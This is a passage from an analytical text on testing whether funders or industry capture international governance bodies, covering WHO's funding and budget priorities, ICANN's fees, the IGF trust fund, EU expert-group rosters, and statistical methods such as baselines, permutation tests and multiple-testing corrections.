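In the 1970s, dues supplied three quarters of WHO's revenue. The World Health Assembly, where member states take WHO's main decisions, stopped raising dues faster than inflation in the early 1980s and ended the inflation adjustment in 1993. Member states therefore created much of the dependence on other funding that critics complain about. *The financial sustainability of the World Health Organization* (Reddy, Mazhar and Lencucha, 2018) reviewed 56 papers on reforming the funding system and found governments still reluctant to pay higher dues.

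Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer (2023), in *Flexibly funding WHO?*, measured how far the shift had gone between 2010 and 2021. They took figures for dues from WHO's yearly reports on what each country owes, and figures for voluntary contributions from its audited accounts and their annexes, which list every contributor. They left out money that WHO only holds for other organisations. They then sorted donors by type and by the income of their home country, and sorted voluntary contributions by how freely WHO could spend them.

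| | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Dues, share of programme budget | 25% | 12% |
| Voluntary contributions, share of programme budget | 75% | 88% |
| Voluntary money for a specified purpose | $2,649m | $6,224m |
| Voluntary money for a broad theme | $14m | $480m |
| Voluntary money for the budget as a whole | $235m | $285m |

WHO changed its categories several times during the period, so Iwunna and colleagues estimated the specified amounts by subtracting the other two kinds from the total. They advise caution when comparing years.

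Voluntary contributions made up 88 per cent of WHO's budget in 2020–21. Specified (earmarked) contributions were 89 per cent of that voluntary money, or about 78 per cent of the whole budget.

The pandemic also affects the comparison, because WHO received $8.0 billion for 2020–21, while the Assembly had approved a budget of $5.8 billion. Dividing the dues by the approved budget instead gives a share of about 16 per cent. None of the extra money went to the base programmes, the part of the budget that covers WHO's regular priorities. Most went to emergencies and polio.

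High-income countries and donors based in them supplied 90 per cent of voluntary contributions to WHO in 2020. The United States, the Gates Foundation and the United Kingdom were the largest donors over the decade, but Germany gave the most in 2020. The Gates Foundation gave $752 million for specified purposes in 2020–21. This was 13 per cent of WHO's approved budget, according to Iwunna and colleagues, but only 9 per cent of the money WHO received.

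Companies gave WHO little. The for-profit sector's share of voluntary contributions fell from 3 per cent in 2016 to 1 per cent in 2020, when drug companies and their foundations together gave $33 million. If funding gives anyone influence over WHO, it is most likely officials of rich governments and one foundation, whereas critics of Codex accuse food companies of undue influence.

WHO's funding is more concentrated than the list of direct donors shows. The Gates Foundation also funds Gavi, a vaccine partnership that contributes to WHO, and Iwunna and colleagues did not trace such indirect payments. Even counting only direct payments, nine donors provided more than 60 per cent of WHO's money in 2018–19, according to M'ikanatha and Welliver's *Strengthening the WHO in the pandemic era* (2021).

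Two facts suggest that donors have limited control over WHO's agenda. Since 2014 the Assembly has approved the whole budget, including the part to be funded by voluntary contributions, so donors choose from priorities that governments have already accepted. Iwunna and colleagues also report that dues cover 95 per cent of staff costs in the base programmes, because voluntary money is too unpredictable to pay salaries from. If so, project money has less influence over these staff than over those working on emergencies and polio. But donors still decide which approved priorities get money, and managing their funding agreements takes up staff time. WHO signed 1,300 of these agreements in 2021.

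#### The American withdrawal

In 2022 WHO's member states agreed to raise their dues to half of the 2022–23 base budget by the end of the decade. This would increase dues from $957 million to $2,182 million per two-year budget. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly approved a 20 per cent increase towards this target and a 2026–27 budget of $4.2 billion, about a fifth less than WHO first proposed.

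The cut was largely a response to the withdrawal of the United States, which gave notice in January 2025 and left a year later. WHO loses flexible money as well as earmarked money. The United States' assessed contribution for 2022–23 was $219 million, or 23 per cent of all dues.

The change will make the usual measure of dependence harder to interpret. Suppose an organisation receives $1 billion in dues and $3 billion in voluntary money, so that dues are 25 per cent of its income. If a donor withdraws $1 billion of the voluntary money, the share rises to 33 per cent, although the organisation has gained no money it can spend freely. An analyst should report the amount of flexible money as well as its share.

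### Comparing budgets with disease burden

None of these figures shows how the money affects WHO's priorities. The best-known attempt to find out is *WHO's budgetary allocations and burden of disease* (Stuckler, King and colleagues, 2008). David Stuckler and Martin McKee worked on it, and later on the sugar guideline study. The 2008 study compared WHO's planned spending on groups of diseases with the harm those diseases cause. It measured harm by deaths and by disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with ill health, weighted by its severity.

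One analysis matched 14 lines of WHO's budget to infectious diseases, five to non-communicable diseases such as cancer and heart disease, and one to injuries. The infectious group also included maternal, perinatal and nutritional conditions. By this count, WHO allocated 87 per cent of its 2006–07 budget to infectious diseases, 12 per cent to non-communicable diseases and less than 1 per cent to injuries.

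Only about two thirds of the budget was for specific diseases. Stuckler and colleagues assumed that the rest, such as work on health policy, was divided in the same way. Without that assumption, the infectious share of the whole budget could be anywhere from 58 per cent, if none of the remaining third went to infectious diseases, to 91 per cent, if all of it did. The researchers found the same overall pattern under other assumptions.

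#### How large the mismatch was

Later writers have overstated the gap. *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* (Wang, 2026) reports that the diseases receiving 87 per cent of the budget caused less than 15 per cent of deaths and DALYs. The 2008 article doesn't support this. Its figure of roughly 11 per cent of deaths is for communicable diseases other than HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which it treats separately.

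According to the same article, non-communicable diseases caused almost half of all DALYs and injuries caused 12 per cent, which leaves about 40 per cent for the infectious group. That group's representation ratio, its share of the budget divided by its share of the burden, was about 2.2. If its share of the burden were 15 per cent, the ratio would be 5.8.

#### Dues and donor money

Stuckler and colleagues also compared the money that member states allocate collectively with the money that donors direct. Sridhar's later figures for 2008–09 look very different, but her percentages do not add up to 100, apparently because they are shares of the whole budget, including work not tied to a particular disease. Rescaling them to cover only the three disease groups makes the two sets easier to compare.

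| Source of money | Infectious | Non-communicable | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dues, 2006–07 (Stuckler and colleagues) | 61% | 38% | 1% |
| Dues, 2008–09 (Sridhar) | 25% | 8% | 4.7% |
| Dues, 2008–09, rescaled | 66% | 21% | 12% |
| Donor money, 2006–07 (Stuckler and colleagues) | 91% | 8% | 1% |
| Donor money, 2008–09 (Sridhar) | 60% | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| Donor money, 2008–09, rescaled | 89% | 6% | 5% |

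In both periods, donors put about nine tenths of their disease money into infectious diseases, compared with less than about two thirds of the disease money from dues. Immunisation and vaccine development accounted for much of the difference. In figures that appear to be for 2004–05, donors provided $512 million for this work and the dues-funded regular budget provided $14 million.

WHO's allocations to Africa and to its Western Pacific region, which includes China and Australia, were split among diseases in nearly the same way. Infectious diseases caused about three quarters of deaths in Africa, while non-communicable diseases caused about the same share in the Western Pacific. If disease burden had driven the budget, the two regions should have received very different mixes of money.

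### Is burden the right yardstick?

Wang criticizes the principle that each disease should receive research money in proportion to the suffering it causes, and she cites the WHO study as an example of the thinking behind it. Her argument is about research funding, but most of it also applies to WHO's budget.

Some of her objections concern what a disease's DALY total leaves out. In 2019 back and neck pain caused 3.4 per cent of global DALYs, and malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8 per cent. Proportional funding would treat the two pairs almost equally, although only malaria and tuberculosis kill people. The total also doesn't show what a given sum can achieve. A cheap vaccine may deserve more money than its target's share of the burden would suggest, because it prevents more harm per dollar.

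Her more original objection concerns how researchers estimate burden. The standard global estimates assign each death to a single medical cause, so they count the death of someone with both HIV and tuberculosis as an HIV death. Smoking contributes to lung cancer, heart disease and other illnesses, so funding for an anti-smoking programme can't be matched to the burden of a single disease. Wang concludes that allocating money by these estimates favours drugs and treatments over public health work, and so can widen health inequalities. She doesn't defend the present distribution, and thinks proportional funding could be a useful starting point if the estimates also counted social causes.

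Stuckler and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They pointed out that SARS then caused no burden but could spread fast, which justified spending on it, and they accepted that burden alone should not set priorities. They argued that most infectious diseases pose no such threat, either because they are confined to certain places or because control programmes already work. The second reason can also support continued funding, since a successful vaccination programme reduces the burden of its disease and will then look overfunded. Cutting it on those grounds could bring the disease back.

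In *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning*, Stürenburg, Forster and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 3.7 million aid projects from 2000 to 2022 by disease. Non-communicable diseases caused 59.5 per cent of global DALYs but received 2.5 per cent of the $332 billion in health aid. HIV and other sexually transmitted infections caused 6 per cent and received 34 per cent. The researchers call this a divergence rather than evidence of misallocation, since it may reflect legitimate goals such as controlling contagion.

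Their results also depend on whether they compare diseases or countries. Funding diverges widely from burden across diseases, which makes donors look indifferent to need. The same donors look responsive when countries are compared, because aid for HIV went mostly where the burden was highest, with a rank correlation of 0.71, and aid for malaria and neglected tropical diseases followed burden more closely, at 0.78.

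### Why a mismatch does not prove donor control

Sridhar and Batniji (2007), in *Misfinancing global health*, proposed using mortality as a baseline for spotting departures that "may be due to political influence", but several other processes would produce the same departures.

Member states and donors may be dividing the work. If governments know that donors will pay for vaccines, they can spend dues on what donors neglect. The difference between the two budgets would then reflect this division, and the dues would not show what governments would do if they controlled all the money. Even so, about 61 per cent of the dues went to infectious diseases, well above their 40 per cent share of the disease burden, so donors cannot be the only cause of the skew.

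Activities also differ in cost. Buying and delivering vaccines is expensive, while writing a guideline or negotiating a treaty mostly takes staff time. The 2003 tobacco treaty was among the most important things WHO had done about non-communicable diseases, but it would hardly show up in a comparison of budgets.

This matters for agenda capture because a governing body can take up an issue without funding it. In the decades up to 2008, health ministers raised more than 40 resolutions on non-communicable diseases at the World Health Assembly, so by that measure the topic was firmly on the agenda. Stuckler and colleagues anticipated this point and argued that only spending shows real commitment. If they are right, donors had the most influence later, when WHO decided which resolutions to act on. That would still be a serious loss of control for the member states, but an analyst who counted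 only resolutions or only dollars would miss it.

### ICANN's fees

ICANN, which has no member states to pay dues, gets most of its money from registries and registrars. In its budget for July 2025 to June 2026, ICANN (2025) expected their fees to supply about $145 million of its $150 million operating income, or 97 per cent.

| Source | Budget, 2025–26 |
|---|---|
| Fees on each registration or renewal | $102.0m |
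| Fixed fees from registries | $28.4m |
| Fees from registrars for accreditation | $14.3m |
| Payment for security and stability work | $2.0m |
| Country-code registries, address registries and sponsors | $3.1m |

A registry generally pays ICANN 25.75 cents and a registrar 20 cents for each registration. Income has since exceeded the budget. ICANN's *Finance and Planning Update* (2026) forecast income of about $169 million for the year and set a budget of $165 million for 2026–27.

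Verisign pays a large part of the fees ICANN collects. In a 2023 complaint, Michael Palage, a consultant and former ICANN director, put the company's payments at $55 million, according to Domain Incite's *Palage’s epic rant as he asks ICANN to cancel Verisign’s .net contract*. That figure is plausible, since 25 cents on each of the roughly 174 million .com and .net names comes to about $43 million, and Verisign also pays a higher rate on .net and the security payment.

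ICANN's income was then about $150 million, of which Verisign paid 37 per cent. The Herfindahl index of ICANN's income was therefore at least 0.13, the square of Verisign's share alone. This means the effective number of payers was at most seven, although ICANN has more than 2,600 registrars.

#### Dependence without instructions

ICANN's registration fees are not earmarked for particular work. ICANN staff draft a budget, the public comments on it and the Board adopts it. A registry that wants ICANN to study abuse, or to ignore it, has to argue for that elsewhere, so the income accounts do not record its preferences. ICANN's accounts show more concentrated dependence than WHO's but reveal less about funders' priorities.

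ICANN's fees give it an interest in growth. It earns more when people register more names or when there are more domain endings, but nothing extra when a registry raises its prices. Each registry pays a fixed $25,750 a year, so 1,000 new endings would bring in about $26 million, nearly a sixth of the 2026–27 budget. ICANN opened a new application round in April 2026. Registries and registrars share this interest, which could shape an agenda without any company asking for anything. But the interest is only a motive, and ICANN's community also had policy reasons for wanting more endings.

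A threat by Verisign to stop paying ICANN would carry less weight than its share of ICANN's funding suggests. Verisign owes the fees under the contracts that let it run .com and .net, which brought in most of its $1.49 billion in revenue in 2023. ICANN and Verisign depend on each other, which may make both reluctant to quarrel. Critics could see this as capture, though others could defend it as stability.

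The closest thing ICANN has had to an earmarked contribution is the $4 million a year that Verisign agreed to pay for security and stability work under a side agreement to its .com contract. Domain Incite reported that ICANN had never publicly disclosed how it spent the money. The terms expired in December 2025, and the 2026–27 budget does not include the payment. At under 3 per cent of ICANN's income, it was too small to set priorities for the whole organisation, but it might have mattered a great deal to one team.

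#### Who attends the meetings

Palage also claimed that the domain industry was coming to dominate attendance at ICANN's meetings, and that ICANN was starting to turn into a trade association. At the last count, 39 per cent of attendees came from the industry. ICANN stopped publishing this breakdown in 2020, so nobody can check whether the share has grown since. ICANN's *By the Numbers* (2025), which covers the October 2025 meeting in Dublin, sorts the 2,125 attendees only by region.

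Even the 39 per cent figure depends on who counts as an attendee. Domain Incite's *Did ICANN pay for most meeting attendees to show up* reports that ICANN staff, directors and event crew made up 28.7 per cent of the people present when in-person meetings resumed in The Hague in 2022. If these groups made up a similar share of the earlier count, the industry would have accounted for about 55 per cent of the other attendees.

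A high share need not mean that the industry dominates policy. ICANN lists "conducting business deals" among the purposes of its meetings, so some of these people come to meet customers. Domain Incite estimated that ICANN could have reimbursed travel for up to a third of the non-staff attendees in The Hague. Since ICANN depends on industry fees, the industry also indirectly pays for some of its critics to attend.

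### The IGF's trust fund

The IGF's secretariat is funded through a UN trust fund to which governments, technical organisations and companies contribute voluntarily. Donors have included ICANN and Google. The fund is much smaller than the budgets of WHO and ICANN, so a small donation can matter. A donation of $100,000 would be 0.06 per cent of ICANN's annual budget, but could cover much of the cost of one secretariat employee.

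The fund's accounts would also omit both the host country's spending on the annual meeting and in-kind help such as Google's funding of live transcription. An analyst should add these to the list of donors before calculating shares.

Donors to the fund have no formal say over the programme, which the advisory group selects. Like ICANN's fees, an unearmarked donation therefore shows who funds the secretariat but not what they want discussed. The host country is the exception because it has a seat on the advisory group.

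### What a stronger test needs

Every study described here compares totals over a period. To show that money changed an agenda, an analyst needs to know when each payment was agreed, when each topic appeared on the agenda, and what happened to similar topics that received no new money.

Money often follows the agenda, so the timing of funding matters. WHO's income rose sharply in 2020–21 because the pandemic had made COVID-19 the top priority for health ministries, but an analyst who saw only the totals might conclude that donors had put the topic on the agenda. The date of a funding agreement is a better guide than the date of payment, since an organisation may start planning as soon as a donor signs.

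A comparison group is necessary because topics also rise on the agenda for reasons unrelated to any donor. In the invented example below, a donor starts funding one topic while a similar topic receives no new funding.

| Agenda items | Three years before | Three years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic with new money | 6 | 15 | +9 |
| Similar topic without it | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| Difference | | | +4 |

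A before-and-after count would attribute nine extra items to the donor, but the comparison reduces this to four. Simcoe's study of the IETF uses the same logic, with nonstandards as the baseline for delay. The comparison assumes that the two topics would otherwise have changed in step, which the analyst can partly check by looking at several earlier years. If the funded topic was already rising faster, the donor may have chosen a growing topic rather than caused its growth.

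WHO has most of the necessary records. Its yearly schedules list contributions by donor and fund, and the agendas of the Assembly and the Executive Board are public and dated. The American withdrawal was a large change in funding with a known date, so an analyst could check whether topics that relied heavily on US money lost more agenda time than others. But the United States gave up its vote at the same time, so a decline could reflect the loss of either the money or the vote. The first Trump administration's suspension of funding in 2020 avoids this problem because the United States was still a member, but it coincided with the pandemic, which changed every topic's place on the agenda.

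At the IGF, an analyst could compare how often the advisory group accepts proposals from donors and from similar non-donor organisations, before and after the donors' first payment. ICANN is the hardest of the three to test because its fees arrive every year and fund every topic. The end of Verisign's security payment is a rare change with a known date, but an analyst would need to know what ICANN had spent the money on before using it.

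## Testing whether a skewed count is evidence of capture

Most rosters that analysts have counted are skewed towards someone, so a skew on its own is weak evidence of capture. Suppose 10 out of 100 bodies are captured, and that industry dominates the committees of nine of these 10 and 60 of the other 90. Of the 69 bodies with a skewed committee, nine are captured, so finding a skew raises the estimated probability of capture only from 10 to 13 per cent.

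To make a stronger case for capture, the analyst has to show that the skew is larger than expected from a defensible baseline, that the over-represented group changed what the body did, and that nothing else explains the change.

### Choosing a baseline

Every baseline rests on a judgement about who ought to be in the room.

| Baseline | Value judgement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General population | Everyone has an equal claim to a seat | Most people lack the knowledge or interest to take part |
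| Affected groups | Seats should follow the stakes | The analyst has to decide whom a decision affects, and how badly |
| Registered participants | Seats should go to people who turn up | People who could not afford to come drop out of the comparison |
| Relevant experts | Seats should follow competence | Firms may employ most of the experts, which makes their dominance look natural |
| Applicants for the post | Selectors should treat candidates alike | Some people never apply because they expect rejection |

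Courts have faced this problem in discrimination cases such as the US Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). The US government accused a school district near St Louis of refusing to hire Black teachers. The trial judge saw nothing odd in their small number, because only about 2 per cent of the pupils were Black. The appeal court compared the staff with all teachers in the city and county of St Louis, 15.4 per cent of whom were Black. The district wanted to count the county alone, where the figure was 5.7 per cent, because the city tried to keep its teaching staff half Black.

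Of the teachers Hazelwood hired in the two years after the law began to cover it, 3.7 per cent were Black. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this share should be compared with the share among qualified teachers in the relevant labour market, not among pupils. That share was 5.7 or 15.4 per cent, depending on how the market was defined. The Court thought the gap from 5.7 might be small enough to weaken the government's case, while the gap from 15.4 might be large enough to reinforce it, and sent the case back for a lower court to decide which market was relevant. It added that the general population is a fair baseline for a skill many people have or can easily learn, such as driving a truck, but is of little use for jobs that need special qualifications. Figures on actual applicants, if anyone could produce them, would be "very relevant".

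The outcome of the case also depended on which teachers were counted. Black teachers were only 1.4 to 1.8 per cent of Hazelwood's whole staff, but that figure included people hired before the law applied. Counting all of a governance body's chairs raises the same problem if some of them took their posts 10 years ago. Recent appointments are better evidence of how the present selectors behave.

Political scientists have no agreed standard either. Halpin, Hojnacki and colleagues (2015), in *Images of an unbiased interest system*, asked 10 specialists in interest representation to describe an unbiased system, because the field had argued about bias for half a century without a benchmark. An analyst should therefore report at least two baselines and defend each one, since a body's critics and defenders will rarely start from the same idea of fairness.

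### How often chance would produce the roster

Suppose a body has 100 members and 10 chairs, and nine of the chairs come from industry. If 55 of the members work for industry, the chance that a random draw of 10 members would include at least nine from industry is:

P = [C(55,9) × C(45,1) + C(55,10)] ÷ C(100,10) ≈ 0.018

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The first term counts the draws with exactly nine industry chairs and the second those with 10.

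| Pool from which chairs come | Industry members in the pool | Chance of nine or more industry chairs |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 members | 55 | 1.8% |
| All 100 members | 80 | 36% |
| 60 members with enough experience to chair | 48 | 35% |

The third row could describe the same body as the first. Industry has 55 of the 100 members in both rows, but 48 of the 60 members with experience. A critic who thinks any member can chair will call the roster suspicious, while a defender who thinks chairs need experience will call it ordinary. They disagree about whether experience is necessary and how people get it.

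In the body with 80 industry members, industry would get all 10 chairs by chance 9.5 per cent of the time. Even that result would not be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so a non-significant result there is not evidence against capture. If industry has captured that body, it did so through the membership, and the analyst should test the membership against an outside baseline.

#### Permutation tests

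Real rosters are usually too complicated for a single formula, but a permutation test can be used instead. The analyst keeps the list of members and chairs fixed, randomly shuffles the sector labels among the members, and recounts the industry chairs. After 10,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles with at least as many industry chairs as the real roster. For the first row of the table, it would be about 1.8 per cent. The same procedure works for statistics that have no convenient formula, such as a Herfindahl index by employer or the number of panels with two speakers from one company.

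The shuffle should reflect how the body fills its chairs. Suppose eight of the 10 chairs lead technical groups, whose 50 members include 45 from industry, and the other two lead policy groups, whose 50 members include 10 from industry. If the analyst shuffles labels separately within each set of groups, nine or more industry chairs turn up about 16 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent when labels are shuffled across all 100 members. Shuffling within groups is the fairer test only if the division of members is not itself a result of capture. If companies packed the technical groups to win the chairs, this test would hide it.

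The analyst should also shuffle people rather than years of service. If the same 10 chairs, nine of them from industry, serve for five years, a yearly table will have 50 entries, 45 of them for industry chairs. A test that treats these entries as 50 separate appointments will greatly overstate the evidence, because only 10 appointments were made. If several members work for the same employer, the analyst should shuffle them as a group, since their appointments may not be independent.

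A p-value of 1.8 per cent means that choosing chairs by lottery would rarely produce a roster this skewed. It does not mean that the body is 98.2 per cent likely to be captured. Governance bodies do not choose chairs by lottery, and the skew may arise because companies are more willing than other organisations to let their staff spend a day a week on the work.

#### Many tests

A critic who tests enough bodies will find one that looks suspicious by chance. If 40 bodies each have 100 members, 55 of them from industry, and draw 10 chairs by lot, the chance that at least one body ends up with nine or more industry chairs is 52 per cent. Singling out that body and reporting only the 1.8 per cent chance of such a result in a single body would be misleading.

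The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 40 tests, 5 per cent becomes 0.125 per cent, and the 1.8 per cent result no longer counts. The limit of 0.56 per cent that Xavier and colleagues applied to sectors at the W3C equals 5 per cent divided by nine. Bonferroni's correction will miss some real cases. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It accepts some false findings but limits their expected proportion among the bodies flagged.

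An analyst who can choose among five baselines, three ways of coding consultants and two time periods has 30 versions of one test, and may report only the most striking. The best protection is to choose the version before seeing the results and to publish that choice.

### Who gets a seat on the EU's expert groups

The European Commission takes advice from hundreds of expert groups, many of them early in policymaking. Campaigners have counted the groups' members for years. ALTER-EU, a coalition for lobbying transparency, describes the result as "corporate domination". Transparency International EU's *Who are the experts?* reports that 98 per cent of the experts advising the Commission's tax department came from the industry it was supposed to regulate. That share is lopsided against almost any baseline, but most groups are harder to judge.

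In *A Politics of Expertise?*, Chalmers (2013) used data on over 800 expert groups and nearly 3,000 interest groups to test whether an organisation's type, money, staff, country, issue area and lobbying aims explained the composition of the expert groups. He concluded that seats went largely to organisations with more resources, EU-wide interests and existing ties to officials, which he described as capture more than a simple demand for expertise.

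The study is a good test of who gets in, but a membership list doesn't record what members did with their seats. Money also buys expertise, so a trade association with 40 staff may win a seat because it can pay for access or because it can answer the Commission's questions. Richer groups would have more seats under either explanation.

*Biased access?* (Rasmussen and Gross, 2014) linked membership of EU advisory committees to the EU's register of interest groups, which served as a baseline. Business dominated the committees, but the selection process did not generally favour it over other types of group. EU-wide organisations did have an advantage, especially on permanent committees, and a larger lobbying budget helped some types of group more than others. If selection does not generally favour business, much of the business majority arises earlier, because more business groups organise and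 register. That may still be a problem, but changing how officials choose members would not fix it.

#### Newer counts

The way interests are classified also affects these results. Vikberg (2020), in *Interest group access to Commission expert groups varies substantially across policy areas*, studied the 223 expert groups that had interest-group members. He found that "specific" interests outnumbered "diffuse" ones, such as consumer and environmental groups, in most of them. But he counted everyone with a clear role in production as specific, including trade unions, so a majority of specific interests is not necessarily an industry majority. Diffuse interests did better in groups on civil rights, social policy and regional policy, and in groups run by the Commission's newer departments. Vikberg points out that such patterns cannot show whether access is normatively biased.

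Arras and Beyers (2019), in *Access to European Union Agencies*, compared participation in the open consultations and advisory committees of nine EU agencies, including those for banking, medicines and food safety. Anyone may answer an open consultation, but the agencies largely choose who sits on their advisory committees, so the consultation respondents serve as a baseline of interested parties.

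| Type of participant | Share of open consultations | Share of committee seats | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses the agency regulates | 54% | 42% | 0.8 |
| Other businesses | 20% | 17% | 0.8 |
| Non-business groups, such as NGOs and unions | 6% | 21% | 3.4 |
| Professional and research bodies | 19% | 19% | 1.0 |

Business held 59 per cent of the committee seats but made up 74 per cent of consultation participants, so it was under-represented by that baseline. It was over-represented if business and everyone else should have equal shares. The consultation baseline also favours business, because few NGOs have the staff to answer technical consultations.

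The agencies differ in ways the pooled figures don't show. At the European Food Safety Authority, regulated businesses made up 24 per cent of consultation participants but 49 per cent of committee members. At the European Medicines Agency, they made up 50 per cent of consultation participants but 7 per cent of committee members, because its committees are meant for patients and health professionals.

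Arras and Beyers also found that an organisation with a seat on a Commission expert group had a 43 per cent chance of a committee seat, compared with 8 per cent for one without. The advantage was about the same for business and other groups. Access seems to accumulate, so a few familiar organisations of any type can end up with most of the seats. In *Understanding bias better*, Redert and Bursens (2024) used qualitative methods to explore bias in the advisory councils of EU agencies.

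### Linking the roster to decisions

A roster cannot show whether an over-represented group had influence. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, compares three methods political scientists use to measure influence.

Process tracing follows a decision step by step, from what a group wanted to whom it met, how officials responded and what they decided. Maria Green Cowles used it to argue that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a club of company leaders, helped bring about the Single European Act of the 1980s. Her evidence was the club's access to decision-makers, the reappearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing. The method can weigh rival explanations in detail, but it needs evidence for every step. If a meeting left no record, the researcher may wrongly conclude that no influence occurred.

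Process tracing also has no agreed scale for measuring influence. One study examined a forum of oil companies that opposed a European fund to compensate for oil spills. The fund was never created, and the forum also succeeded in moving decisions to the international level. The researcher nevertheless judged the forum not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür thinks that a group that achieved its aims should count as highly influential.

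Reputational surveys, which Dür calls the attributed influence method, ask participants or outside experts who has influence. They are cheap and can cover every channel at once, but they measure perceptions. In EU trade policy, for example, NGOs complain that business dominates, while business lobbyists complain about the power of NGOs. Groups may exaggerate their influence to impress members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Experts may just repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful, which is what the survey is supposed to test.

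Preference attainment compares outcomes with what each actor wanted. Because it uses only preferences and outcomes, it can detect influence through secret channels, but it cannot separate influence from luck. In a hypothetical example, a draft standard requires 12 safety tests, a company wants eight, a campaign group wants 16, and the final text requires nine. The result is one test away from what the company wanted and seven away from what the campaign group wanted. But the company could have got this result without influencing anyone if the secretariat had already planned to cut the number to save money, or if a government with more weight had asked for nine for its own reasons.

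Opening demands can also distort the measure. If the company had started by asking for only one test, it would appear to be eight tests away from the outcome, and the campaign group would look more successful. Asking people afterwards what they really wanted helps only if they answer honestly.

A variant called paired comparisons takes every pair of actors and gives one point to the actor whose position was closer to the outcome, or half a point to each if they tie. (Dür's printed formula has the inequality reversed.) The researcher discounts wins that had causes other than the actor's influence. Ten actors make 45 pairs, but the nearly 1,000 participants in the EU code of practice would make about half a million. The method also penalises actors with extreme positions. When it was applied to the 1992 climate convention, the United States scored well below the EU and Japan, although it may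 have moved the text furthest from where it would otherwise have been.

Dür expects process tracing to underestimate influence and preference attainment to overestimate it, so he recommends combining them. If the two methods disagree, the analyst at least learns that the case is uncertain. He also wants larger samples, as in an American project that chose 98 issues by asking randomly selected lobbyists what they had worked on last. In that project, a group's money was a weak predictor of success, and business was only slightly more successful than other groups. Those results cover issues that somebody was already lobbying on, so they provide little evidence about control of the agenda.

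### Designs that address cause

A correlation between seats and outcomes does not show that the seats produced the outcomes. Comparing bodies helps, as comparing standards with nonstandards did in Simcoe's study of delay at the IETF. Arras and Beyers could make such a comparison because the founding laws of six of their nine agencies name the types of stakeholder to include. In those six, non-business groups were clearly more likely than regulated businesses to gain a seat, relative to their numbers. In the other three, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. This suggests that membership rules work, but three agencies make a very small comparison group, and legislators may write such rules where they already expect officials to welcome NGOs.

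Rule changes allow a stronger comparison because analysts can compare counts from before and after a known date. According to Transparency International EU, the European Parliament froze the budget for the Commission's expert groups in 2012 and again in 2014 over their imbalance and secrecy. ALTER-EU then examined the groups created after the first freeze ended. Measuring the freeze's effect would also require the same count for groups created before it and for advisory bodies it did not touch. Reform usually follows a scandal, when the industry share is unusually high, so the share would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

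Timing can also reveal reverse causation. If a company's favourite topics were already rising on the agenda two years before its employee became chair, the appointment may have resulted from the topics' success. A sudden rise soon after the appointment, followed by a fall when the chair leaves, would be much harder to explain without the chair's influence.

Random assignment sometimes creates a natural experiment. The IGF's secretariat randomly assigns the members of its advisory group to the teams that grade workshop proposals, so some teams will include more company employees than others by chance. If those teams gave company-run workshops higher marks, on average, than other teams did, the employees would be the likely cause. The secretariat would have to release the grades by team, and the test would probably need several years of data because companies organise few workshops. The test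 covers only the grading, since the full group can still change the programme when balancing it.

### What no record shows

Even a perfect roster and a full set of drafts would leave out four things.

A count of proposals misses issues that nobody raises, which Bachrach and Baratz called nondecisions. An official may also drop an idea after anticipating the response. Dür gives the example of the EU's farm policy, where the Commission probably considers how farm lobbies will react before it proposes a reform. Studies that draw their cases from databases of proposals underestimate influence because those databases exclude whatever lobbyists stopped before the Commission made a proposal.

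An analyst can test for missing issues by collecting grievances from outside the body. Suppose court cases, press reports and complaints to other organisations yield 40 grievances within the body's mandate, 20 against large companies and 20 against others. If three of the grievances against large companies and nine of the others reached the agenda, a gap at least that large in that direction would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The list covers more than the minutes do, but it will omit grievances that nobody voiced anywhere, and perhaps those against large companies were weaker.

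Self-censorship is harder to find, because a transcript does not show why someone stayed silent. Confidential interviews can help, particularly with people who stopped attending, though those with the most to fear may refuse.

Third, a group that expects to lose in one body can take the issue to another, as the oil companies did. The issue will then seem to fade away in the first body's records. An analyst should search for the same topic and the same people in neighbouring organisations over the following year or two.

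Fourth, delegates often submit drafts written by private authors, such as trade associations. Earlier versions of a file, or wording shared with an association's own papers, sometimes reveal this. Shared wording can also come from a common source, such as an older standard, so the analyst needs to establish which text came first.

### When people know what is being counted

A measure works best before anyone has a reason to manipulate it. Suppose company employees hold 12 of a committee's 20 seats, and critics start publishing the 60 per cent figure. If three of the 12 resign from their companies and return as consultants to the same firms, the published share drops to 45 per cent and nothing else changes. Transparency International EU has also seen industry employees sitting as experts for member states, while the Commission and the other members took them for civil servants. A count by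 official label would record them as government representatives.

Governance bodies also have an incentive to improve their figures. Arras and Beyers argue that agencies seek balanced committees partly to protect their reputation for independence. An agency can do this sincerely, or it can add NGOs to a committee that meets twice a year and leave a small drafting team unchanged. A balanced roster is therefore weaker evidence of a balanced process once critics start publishing rosters.

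Analysts can make manipulation harder by classifying participants by who pays them, counting their employers over the previous three years, and auditing a random sample of declared affiliations. They can also count who holds influential posts, such as editor or drafter, though companies will then compete for those posts. Changing the measure every year would also make manipulation harder, but results from different years would no longer be comparable, so it is better to keep one measure fixed and add new ones alongside it.

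### The costs of being wrong

A false accusation of capture can drive competent engineers out of a body, persuade companies to move the work somewhere less open, and make the public less willing to believe the next accusation. Missed capture can leave a biased rule in force for years. People harmed by a false accusation know it and will complain, while those harmed by missed capture are often scattered and unaware of it, so analysts and institutions may worry more about false accusations than they should.

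How much evidence is enough depends on the proposed remedy. Let p be the probability of capture, F the cost of applying the remedy to a body that is not captured, and M the cost of leaving a captured body alone. If the remedy works, applying it is better on average when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

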